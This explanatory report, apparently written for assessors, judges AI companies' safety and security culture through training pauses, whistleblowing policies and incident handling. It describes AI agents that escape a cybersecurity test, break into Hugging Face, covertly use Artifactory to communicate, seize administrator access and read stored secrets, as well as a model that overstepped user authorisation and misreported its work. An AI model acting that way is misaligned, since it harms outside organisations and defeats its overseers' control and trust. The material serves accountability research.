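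The change seems to have lasted. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but thezvi reads the company's October S-1 to mean that Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own and do the rest only if the whole industry does. In the same filing, the company warned of almost exactly the situation the old pledge covered. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it said new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

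On the first day of trading, Amodei went further, writing that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. He did not make this conditional on what rivals do. If he meant it literally, Anthropic could put the unconditional pledge back into its safety framework. Until it does, an assessor should give more weight to the framework than to the letter.

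### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled model

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model got limited access to the internet.

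The September pause was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not have known that the pause was over. Anyone using a pause as evidence should record the date it ended, which companies have less reason to advertise than the date it began.

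The cost of the pauses is difficult to estimate. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 70% in the third quarter, so the pauses did not visibly hurt sales. But that revenue came from models OpenAI had already trained, and a pause in training would cost money later if it delayed the next model.

No regulator ordered either pause, but OpenAI's agents had got into other organisations' systems, and the company would have risked lawsuits and new laws if it had carried on. So the pauses were voluntary in a narrower sense than Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

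When OpenAI resumed training after the September pause, it cut off the models' access to the internet. This may be a more meaningful sacrifice than the pause itself, because it could slow OpenAI's work on agents, which have to operate on live websites, for as long as the restriction lasts. An assessor should check every few months whether the restriction is still in force and what exceptions OpenAI has made.

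OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). The model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the model was also more likely to mislead users about what it had done.

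The cancellation is better evidence than the pauses because OpenAI's own tests found the problem before release. But it probably cost the company less than it seems to have. Origo notes that OpenAI can use the underlying model as the basis for later ones, so the company kept much of what it had paid for. On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, two and a half to seven weeks after 6.1 would have come out. Businesses might also have refused to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Holding back a model that was dangerous to the public but worked perfectly for customers would have cost OpenAI more.

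The announcement came less than three weeks after Christiano joined the SSC, but the failed tests could explain the decision even if he had no part in it. An assessor with access should ask whether the committee ordered the cancellation or was only told about it.

GPT-6.2 is the test of whether the caution lasted. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that the company expanded monitoring and tightened its filters. OpenAI released it two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, when good news about OpenAI would have been especially valuable. The timing may be a coincidence. Comparing the two models' results on the tests that 6.1 failed would show whether OpenAI solved the problem or lowered its standard. The first place to look is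 the safety section of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, followed by the model's system card, the longer document in which a developer reports its tests.

### Smaller delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic wrote on 31 August 2026 that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These are simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and reward, and some give a model more opportunity to do damage than others. The pause cost less than halting all training, because work could continue in the other environments. It followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into outside organisations. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available, so the pause doesn't seem to have weakened Anthropic's competitive position. An assessor would want to know which environments Anthropic resumed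 using and what had changed in them.

There is less evidence in Meta's case. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as capable of restraining itself. To apply the tests and tell a safety delay from an ordinary one, an outsider would need to know the original launch date, the fault that caused the delay, and the change that ended it.

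### Care or lack of preparation

A company without serious problems has no need to pause, so a pause is partly evidence that something went wrong. OpenAI's September pause can support either of two conclusions.

| Fact | As evidence of care | As evidence of poor preparation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | It accepted a broad and expensive halt | It couldn't tell which work was safe to continue |
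| Teams of its agents tried to break out, and found unknown flaws | It tested its defences before restarting | It could have run the same exercise before the incident |
| It cut off internet access when training resumed | It chose a stricter rule | It could have adopted the rule after the July attack |
| This was its second pause in three months, as The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* points out | It stopped both times | The first set of repairs was not enough |

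The two conclusions can cancel each other out if prepared companies have fewer serious problems but are more likely to stop when they have one.

| | Prepared company | Unprepared company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious problem this quarter | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of stopping if it has one | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a problem followed by a pause | 18% | 18% |

On these invented figures, prepared and unprepared companies are equally likely to have a problem and then pause, so an assessor who started out 30% confident that the company was prepared should still be 30% confident afterwards. The problem would lower confidence to 12.5%, and the pause would bring it back to 30%. If the company had carried on instead, confidence would have dropped to 2%. The pause should therefore raise confidence considerably, but an assessor who counts it and ignores the problem will end up far too confident.

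Better information about the problem can show which explanation is more likely. Care is more likely if the company's own tests found the fault before it harmed anyone outside, or if the company had written down in advance what would make it stop and what would let it restart. The GPT-6.1 case meets the first condition, but the attack on Hugging Face does not. Independent checks of the repairs would also help. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but as of October they had not verified the fixes.

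The conclusion also depends on the date. OpenAI may have been unprepared for its own agents in September and better prepared in October because of what it learned during the pause. Another agent escaping through a similar gap would suggest the repairs were too narrow. It would be a better sign than either of these if OpenAI paused over a new kind of fault that it found before any agent reached the outside world.

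## Finding out whether staff can raise concerns

A company can pause over a new fault only if whoever notices it tells someone with the power to act. At an AI company, the person who notices might be a junior engineer who sees an odd test result a week before a launch. An assessor can use five kinds of evidence to judge what that engineer would do. From roughly weakest to strongest, they are the written policy on raising concerns, records of how often staff use it, staff surveys, the treatment of people who have spoken up, and departures. Departures are the strongest evidence because people who resign over safety usually give something up, but they are also the easiest to misread.

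### California's rules

The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 (reproduced by FindLaw) forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's safety rules. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

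Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal channel. The company has to:

- let these employees report anonymously;
- send the person who made the report an update every month on the investigation and what the company has done;
- share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone whom a report accuses.

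Directors therefore receive this information without asking for it, and a manager who left a report out of the quarterly file would break the law.

An employee who sues only has to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have punished them anyway.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, finds several gaps in the law. The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. Contractors have no protection, though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident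 with one of a few listed causes. One of these is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An engineer who feared that criminals would direct a model to shut down hospitals might therefore have no protection under this part of the law. But any employee is still protected when reporting a breach of SB 53 itself, which makes it illegal for a large developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

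The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that atomic tests in Nevada were lawful but still harmed people's health. The exclusion could matter at companies that sell models to the military.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every eleven minutes, so the prospect of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent. The law firm ZwillGen notes that from January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of what employees have reported. The summary will combine the figures and remove names, so it may show how often staff use these rights but not at which companies.

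### Measure 8.3 of the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers culture more broadly. Companies that sign the code promise to promote a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3 (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The measure gives seven examples of signs of a healthy risk culture. The right-hand column suggests evidence an assessor could request for each.

| Example in Measure 8.3 | Evidence to request |
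|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff | Dates and content of the briefings |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | A decision that changed after a challenge |
| Staff who assess risk have the incentives and independence to do so without bias | Who decides their pay and promotion |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | The questions, the response rate and the results by team |
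| Staff use internal channels, and the company acts on their reports | Numbers of reports and what followed |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks | What happened to each person who did |

These are examples, joined by "and/or", so a company can sign the code and never survey its staff. The last example covers information given to authorities, not to journalists. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, and it applies only to those that signed it. Meta refused to sign when the code came out in 2025.

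### Scores for written policies

The *AI Safety Index* for summer 2026 contains the most detailed comparison of whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most of which it took from international standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. None of the other five averaged above 1.0, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero on every item.

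All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems for raising concerns work, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how many people suffer retaliation after a report. The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so a zero doesn't establish that a company lacks something, and some of the nine may well collect such figures.

This rule has a large effect on the averages. When all 29 items count equally, one unknown item can lower a company's average by up to 0.34 points. The published averages instead give equal weight to five groups of items, so items in smaller groups count for more. The table shows these averages recalculated from the institute's item scores.

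| Company | Published average | All items weighted equally | Items scored zero | Average without the zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 5.9 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Google | 5.6 | 5.9 | 9 | 8.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 5.8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 4.9 | 13 | 8.9 |

Meta would move from fourth place to second if every zero reflected missing information and the hidden parts of each policy were as good as the visible ones. That assumption is too generous, because a published policy that doesn't mention a right of appeal probably doesn't offer one. The true averages should lie between those that count every zero and those that leave the zeros out. The differences between the top three companies are too small to be meaningful.

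A zero can be hard to interpret. For one item, the institute looked for a system that lets investigators and an anonymous reporter write to each other, and gave Anthropic 10 and OpenAI, Google and Meta zero. But SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to people who report anonymously, which is hard to do without such a system. LawAI considered OpenAI the only company known to meet the law's definition of a large developer in January 2026. So OpenAI either has such a system and hasn't described it, or has a legal problem. An assessor could email OpenAI to find out which.

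Individual items are therefore more useful than the average. Anthropic scored zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while OpenAI and Google scored 10. OpenAI was the only company with full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days. Google has no public policy, and much of its score depends on its own answers to the institute's survey, which outsiders can't check against a document.

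### Why xAI scores well in one study and fails in another

Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's safety framework 50% for tone and risk culture, a good score in a study where the median overall score was 18%. About six months later, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave xAI an F for governance and accountability.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the promises in each framework, while the Index's grade also covers the company's legal structure, whether its whistleblowing policy is public, the quality of that policy, and its record of handling dissent. xAI had no public policy and averaged 1.0 on the 29 items. It has stated that its employees have whistleblower protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Someone scoring only promises can give credit for that statement even though no procedure behind it is public.

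The F is more relevant to whether xAI's staff can raise concerns, but it partly reflects the company's secrecy. xAI didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey, so the panel had to rely on what the company had said the year before.

### Records of use

A whistleblowing policy doesn't protect staff if nobody uses it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report wrongdoing in the industry, distinguishes publishing a policy from publishing evidence that it works. AIWI's *AI Companies* finds that none of six leading AI companies publishes such evidence. Its table lists only OpenAI as having published a policy, but Anthropic now has a public one too.

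The most useful figures would be the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, what the company did about them, and how many of the people who made them have since left. AIWI cites a Dutch study in which 54% of 70 companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases, so asking for such figures isn't unusual. Large developers in California also have to compile reports for their directors every quarter, so they can't easily claim that counting would be a burden.

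More internal reports can be a good sign. AIWI describes research at George Washington University on nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to count a lack of reports in a company's favor.

### Surveys of staff

The Index's benchmarks for a company's reporting culture include at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months, and leaders who publicly praise internal critics.

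Even at a company that meets the 70% benchmark, about two people in a team of six might not agree that they could speak without fear, and one of them might be the only person who understands a fault.

The response rate also matters, because people who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to answer the survey. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 400 answer, and 75% of those agree. The company appears to pass, but if only half of the 600 who didn't answer would have agreed, the true figure is 60%. An assessor should therefore ask for the response rate before looking at the result.

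Several outside groups have surveyed or interviewed AI workers, but none of the results can yet be compared with the 70% benchmark.

- Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns, for fear of damaging their reputation. Before applying this to frontier companies, an assessor should find out who ran the study and how many respondents worked at one. It also matters whether the 82% had kept quiet once or did so regularly, since most people in any job have held something back in a meeting.
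- University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research which found that workplace culture stops engineers from acting on risks they recognise. The researchers plan to test this in a larger survey.
- Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, covered a report for the US government on the serious concerns of staff at leading companies. That staff were worried doesn't show whether they could say so to their managers.

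AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff have, which channels they know of, and what stops them from speaking up. According to AIWI, respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI will not compare or rank companies. This should make people more willing to answer, but the results won't show whether one company is better than another. Staff also choose whether to take part, and those with a grievance have more reason to.

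Surveying staff is difficult. AIWI promises that it collects no metadata, but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors. A nervous engineer who noticed this contradiction could reasonably abandon the survey. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI says that an unnamed AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at employees. A company might have legitimate reasons to object to outsiders contacting its staff, but employees who heard about the letter would probably be less willing to take part.

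An earlier AIWI survey gives examples of fear about raising concerns. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking how the company's whistleblowing procedure worked. Another expected using it to lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took the internal whistleblowing training.

### What happened to people who spoke up

Staff learn more about whether they can raise concerns from what happened to the last person who did than from any policy. An assessor should record each known case, including the concern, what the company did, each side's account, and whether a court or another independent body has decided the matter.

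In the best-known case at OpenAI, Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. For many, that equity was most of their wealth. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. The company removed the clause and released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. The next month, current and former employees of AI companies published a call for a "right to warn" the public about risks.

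These terms also affect older evidence. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who didn't criticize the company may have had no complaints, or may have risked losing a lot of money by speaking. An assessor should give little weight to the absence of complaints from that period.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it now uses non-disparagement terms only where it and the employee agree not to criticise each other. It still has confidentiality clauses that can limit some public disclosures, with exceptions for reporting to regulators or raising a concern internally. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024.

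Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote the memoir *Careless People*. At Meta's request, an arbitrator issued an emergency order forbidding her to promote the book or disparage the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta argues that she signed the agreement when she left, but so did most people whom such agreements silence. Her book is mostly not about AI, but an AI researcher at Meta who is thinking about speaking publicly has surely heard of the case.

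The Index's reviewers concluded that Meta's enforcement undermined its reasonable policy scores. The item scores contained a hint of this. Meta received 10 for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation, but zero on whether it states that non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent people from reporting safety problems.

Other cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google denies his claim. A judge rejected all the claims of another Google employee, Victoria Woodall, who said that the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's misconduct. Simply counting these accusations would hide large differences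 in the evidence for each, and none concerns a warning about a dangerous model.

Dismissals are also the most visible form of retaliation, but perhaps not the most common. AIWI followed six named AI whistleblowers. One still works for the company where they raised the concern, three have founded organisations to hold AI companies to account, and one won in court but can't find a job. An assessor should check on people a year or two after they raise a concern, because a company can keep them on the payroll but give them nothing important to do.

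### Letters and private conversations

Staff sometimes speak as a group, which is safer than speaking alone. In July 2026, staff at AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". An assessor using such a letter as evidence should work out what share of each company's staff signed it and how many gave their names, then check how many still work there a year later. If 200 people sign and 15% of staff leave in a normal year, about 30 signatories would leave even without retaliation, so a company that has lost 60 should explain why.

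The signatories' safety also depends on whether managers disliked the letter. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has almost the same title as the letter. Staff may have persuaded him, or he may have already agreed with them. Either way, signing a letter takes less courage when the chief executive supports it, so a letter that management opposes is a better test of whether staff can raise concerns.

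In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a colleague wrote in a group chat that this was what they had all been saying, and another was glad that he had made the chat's views public. Anthropic's staff evidently felt able to say such things to each other. There is also some evidence that they could say them to management, as six people told the newspaper that AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development.

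Managers may hear a concern and do nothing about it. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which relays reporting by Axios in November 2026, describes researchers at both companies who fear that new internal models are becoming too powerful to use safely. They accuse management of putting the AI race ahead of safety. An assessor should record separately whether staff can speak and whether speaking changes anything, because staff will eventually stop raising concerns if nothing ever changes, even at a company where nobody has been punished.

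### Counting departures

Resignations need to be compared with normal turnover, which news reports often fail to do when they treat a few departures as a sign of crisis. If a safety team has 30 members and the company normally loses 15% of its staff a year, four or five people would leave the team in an average year. The chance that five or more leave is about 48%, so five departures are almost no evidence of a crisis. Nine or more would leave by chance in only about 3% of years.

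That 3% applies to a team the assessor chose in advance. If the company has ten such teams, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of them will lose nine or more people in a normal year. If a journalist notices that team and writes about it, the departures may still be due to chance.

The 15% figure is invented, and the best substitute is the turnover of other technical teams at the same company. If the safety team loses 30% of its staff and the other teams lose 15%, pay and the job market are unlikely to explain the difference, because they affect every team. In a growing team, the turnover rate also depends on whether departures are divided by the team's original size or its average size. If six people leave a team that grows from 20 to 40, turnover is 30% of the original size but 20% of the average size. The average size gives a fairer comparison with other teams.

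The same arithmetic applies to a whole company. If 15% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees left each year, about 15 would leave every week, so we can't learn anything from the fact of Coxon's resignation alone. What he said and what he gave up make it informative. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was only seeking attention before becoming rich.

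His warning was mostly about the whole industry, so it is weaker evidence of how Anthropic treats concerns. 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, criticised the company's own culture in an essay and argued for standards like those of the nuclear industry. The most valuable parts of such an essay are claims that others could check, such as that the company skipped a test or that a named committee received a warning.

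Where departing staff go is also informative. A researcher who joins a rival that builds similar models probably doesn't object to the technology itself, but may well object to how the first company handled it. One who leaves the industry may have concluded that no company handles it well, or may just be exhausted by the work.

### When nobody complains

A company where nobody complains may have staff who trust their managers, or staff who are afraid of them. An assessor can't tell which from the number of reports, as these invented figures show.

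| | Staff trust managers | Staff fear managers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious concerns that staff have in a year | 5 | 50 |
| Share that they report | 80% | 8% |
| Reports | 4 | 4 |

How staff raise concerns can also help show whether they trust the reporting system. If they do, most reports should be signed, and staff should be able to say what happened to the last one. If they are afraid, more reports will be anonymous, and concerns will reach journalists before they reach managers. AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through the press. Leaks are also an imperfect sign, because staff who are watched closely enough may neither complain nor leak.

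Known incidents offer a better test, because the assessor can be sure that there was something to report. After an AI company's agents break out of a test environment, for instance, an assessor with access can ask who noticed the weakness beforehand. If somebody reported it and managers did nothing, the reporting channel works and the problem is how managers respond. If several people noticed and none reported it, the assessor should ask each of them why. If nobody noticed, the problem is the company's monitoring, and a better whistleblowing policy would not have helped.

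## Judging security culture from reviews and incidents

A company's security culture largely determines whether anyone there notices a weakness before an attacker does. Outsiders can see much less of this culture than of safety policy. A company can safely publish its whistleblowing procedure, but a list of the servers that hold its model weights and the alarms that cover them would mostly help thieves. Some secrecy is therefore good practice, as when OpenAI found a flaw in Artifactory, a product that stores software packages, in July 2026 and privately reported it to the developer, JFrog. Publishing the flaw at once would have exposed everyone else who used the product.

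A careless company can also avoid criticism by staying silent. The Future of Life Institute says its *AI Safety Index* cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights. The summer 2026 edition, which used evidence collected until 3 June, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests. About a week before that cutoff, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the reviewers had no way of knowing this.

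### What outsiders can still see

| Sign | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published security target | Which attackers the company means to stop | It may describe a plan, not the present defences |
| Outside certification, such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2 | An auditor checked that the company has certain controls | The company largely chooses which systems the audit covers |
| Bug bounty | The company pays strangers to report faults | It may cover products but not research systems |
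| Speed of disclosure | How the company treats victims and the public | Only known incidents count |
| Repeated failures | Whether repairs reach the cause | Outsiders need details to tell whether two failures are alike |

Even a company with a weak culture can afford the first three and prepare them in advance. Disclosure and repeated failures are better evidence because they show what people did when security was embarrassing or expensive.

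### RAND's five security levels

A claim to have strong security means little unless the company says which attackers it aims to stop. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Resources for a typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
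| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

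The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework uses this scale. It recommends SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. We can't tell from these recommendations which level Google has reached.

When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups but excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale without part of the insider threat. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists security controls and doesn't use RAND's scale. All these policies change, so an assessor should check the current versions and read the exclusions first, because they are usually more informative than the headline claims.

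RAND designed the levels to measure protection against theft, so a high level doesn't establish that a company can contain its own agents. But the two problems overlap, because an agent running on a company's servers is in much the same position as an insider. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A human intruder in the same position could presumably have read them too. Such an incident would be strong evidence against a company's claim to have reached SL3 for systems like these.

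### How a US review board judged Microsoft

The best public model for judging a security culture is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge credentials for email accounts. They read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations.

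The review board, which combined government officials and private experts, had far more access than most outsiders get. It spent about seven months gathering evidence from 20 organisations and experts and completing its review. Microsoft gave briefings and written submissions, and the board thought the company had answered every question as well as it could. The board also interviewed other large cloud companies about their security.

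It then looked for the decisions behind the failures. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this when the work proved difficult. In 2021 it had let a newly acquired company's laptop join its network without detecting that hackers had compromised the laptop. The US State Department discovered the intrusion using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

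The board gave seven grounds for concluding that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Any one of them could happen at a well-run company, but all seven together are hard to blame on bad luck.

| Ground | Why it bears on culture |
|---|---|
| A series of avoidable errors | Several people or teams had a chance to prevent the intrusion |
| A customer, not Microsoft, found it | The company was not watching one of its most valuable secrets |
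| Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked | Better security was practical at the time |
| The compromised laptop in 2021 | A different team had failed earlier |
| Slow correction of false public statements | Managers knew the truth and chose to wait |
| A separate intrusion, disclosed in January 2024 | The weaknesses went beyond one key |
| The importance of Microsoft's products | The company should meet a higher standard |

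The seventh ground sets the standard and adds no evidence about how Microsoft behaved. The fifth is perhaps the most revealing, because the failure it describes involved no attacker. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely root cause for the intrusion. It admitted to the board in November that this was inaccurate, but didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

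The board also interviewed other companies, so it didn't look only at the one that failed. If Microsoft's competitors had lacked the same controls, the intrusion would have been evidence about the whole industry. The comparison is imperfect because the board knew about the intrusion and may have judged Microsoft's choices more harshly as a result.

The board could not compel evidence and depended on Microsoft's cooperation. The US government dismissed its members in January 2025. Journalists, state attorneys general and researchers whom a company invited in have instead provided the outside scrutiny of the 2026 AI incidents.

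### Six questions to ask about an incident

1. What did the company know beforehand, and who knew it?
2. Who found the incident?
3. How long did the company take to tell the victims, the authorities and the public?
4. Could outsiders investigate, and what were they allowed to ask?
5. What did the company change?
6. Did something similar happen again?

Answering the third question takes two measurements. The time between an incident and the company's discovery of it depends mainly on monitoring. The time between discovery and disclosure depends on what managers decide to do with bad news, so it is usually better evidence of culture.

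### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* openly describes what the company's staff had already seen.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw unauthorised internet access, and an agent using Artifactory as a message board | Leaders who handled the July incident did not learn the significance of the message board |
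| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Responders took it offline and blocked the routes they had found |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |

The agents had internet access again within about a day of the restart. OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about, but the people making the repairs didn't understand how much the agents had been communicating.

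The most informative decision is the one on 27 June, when staff traced a warning to its source and let the test continue. This was partly defensible, since a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. But responders had also found that agents were using Artifactory to move through the network. An assessor with access should ask whether the on-call staff had authority to stop the test, and what they thought would happen to them if they stopped it unnecessarily.

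OpenAI now accepts that its response was too slow, though its wording varies. Its technical report describes a missed opportunity, saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, concedes a mistake by using "should" instead of "could", and admits to weaknesses in how the company escalated warnings.

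California's attorney general goes further, arguing that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). He sued the company on 16 November 2026, and no court has tested the claims. Sam Altman rejects the attorney general's description, though he called the incident a complete mistake (Infobae, *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado*, 2026).

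### Who found the attack, and how soon OpenAI disclosed it

Hugging Face found the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged odd activity in the company's own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that OpenAI connected this activity to the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

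OpenAI used automated monitors to read agents' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests, where they might have caught the attack sooner. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI tested them after the incident, when it knew what to look for and had used the incident to improve its monitoring methods. The more useful fact for judging culture is that OpenAI left the monitors off while testing how well its most capable models could hack, with some of the models' other safeguards also removed.

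Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. This was very fast, but Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server in their own records, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. The quick disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of a good culture than it would have been if nobody outside OpenAI had been about to find out.

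### What the outside investigators could ask

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain the terms of the investigation unusually clearly. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of a model, which they estimate cost about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

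| | Review of Microsoft | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided the scope | The US secretary of homeland security | OpenAI chose the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators |
| Time | About seven months | Six days on site, within four weeks |
| Main sources | 20 organisations and experts, and Microsoft's submissions | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages and nine researchers |
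| Management decisions | Included | Excluded |
| Comparison with other companies | Yes | No |

The seven questions all concerned the agents and the test. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its researchers. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and that they can't rule out deliberate deception.

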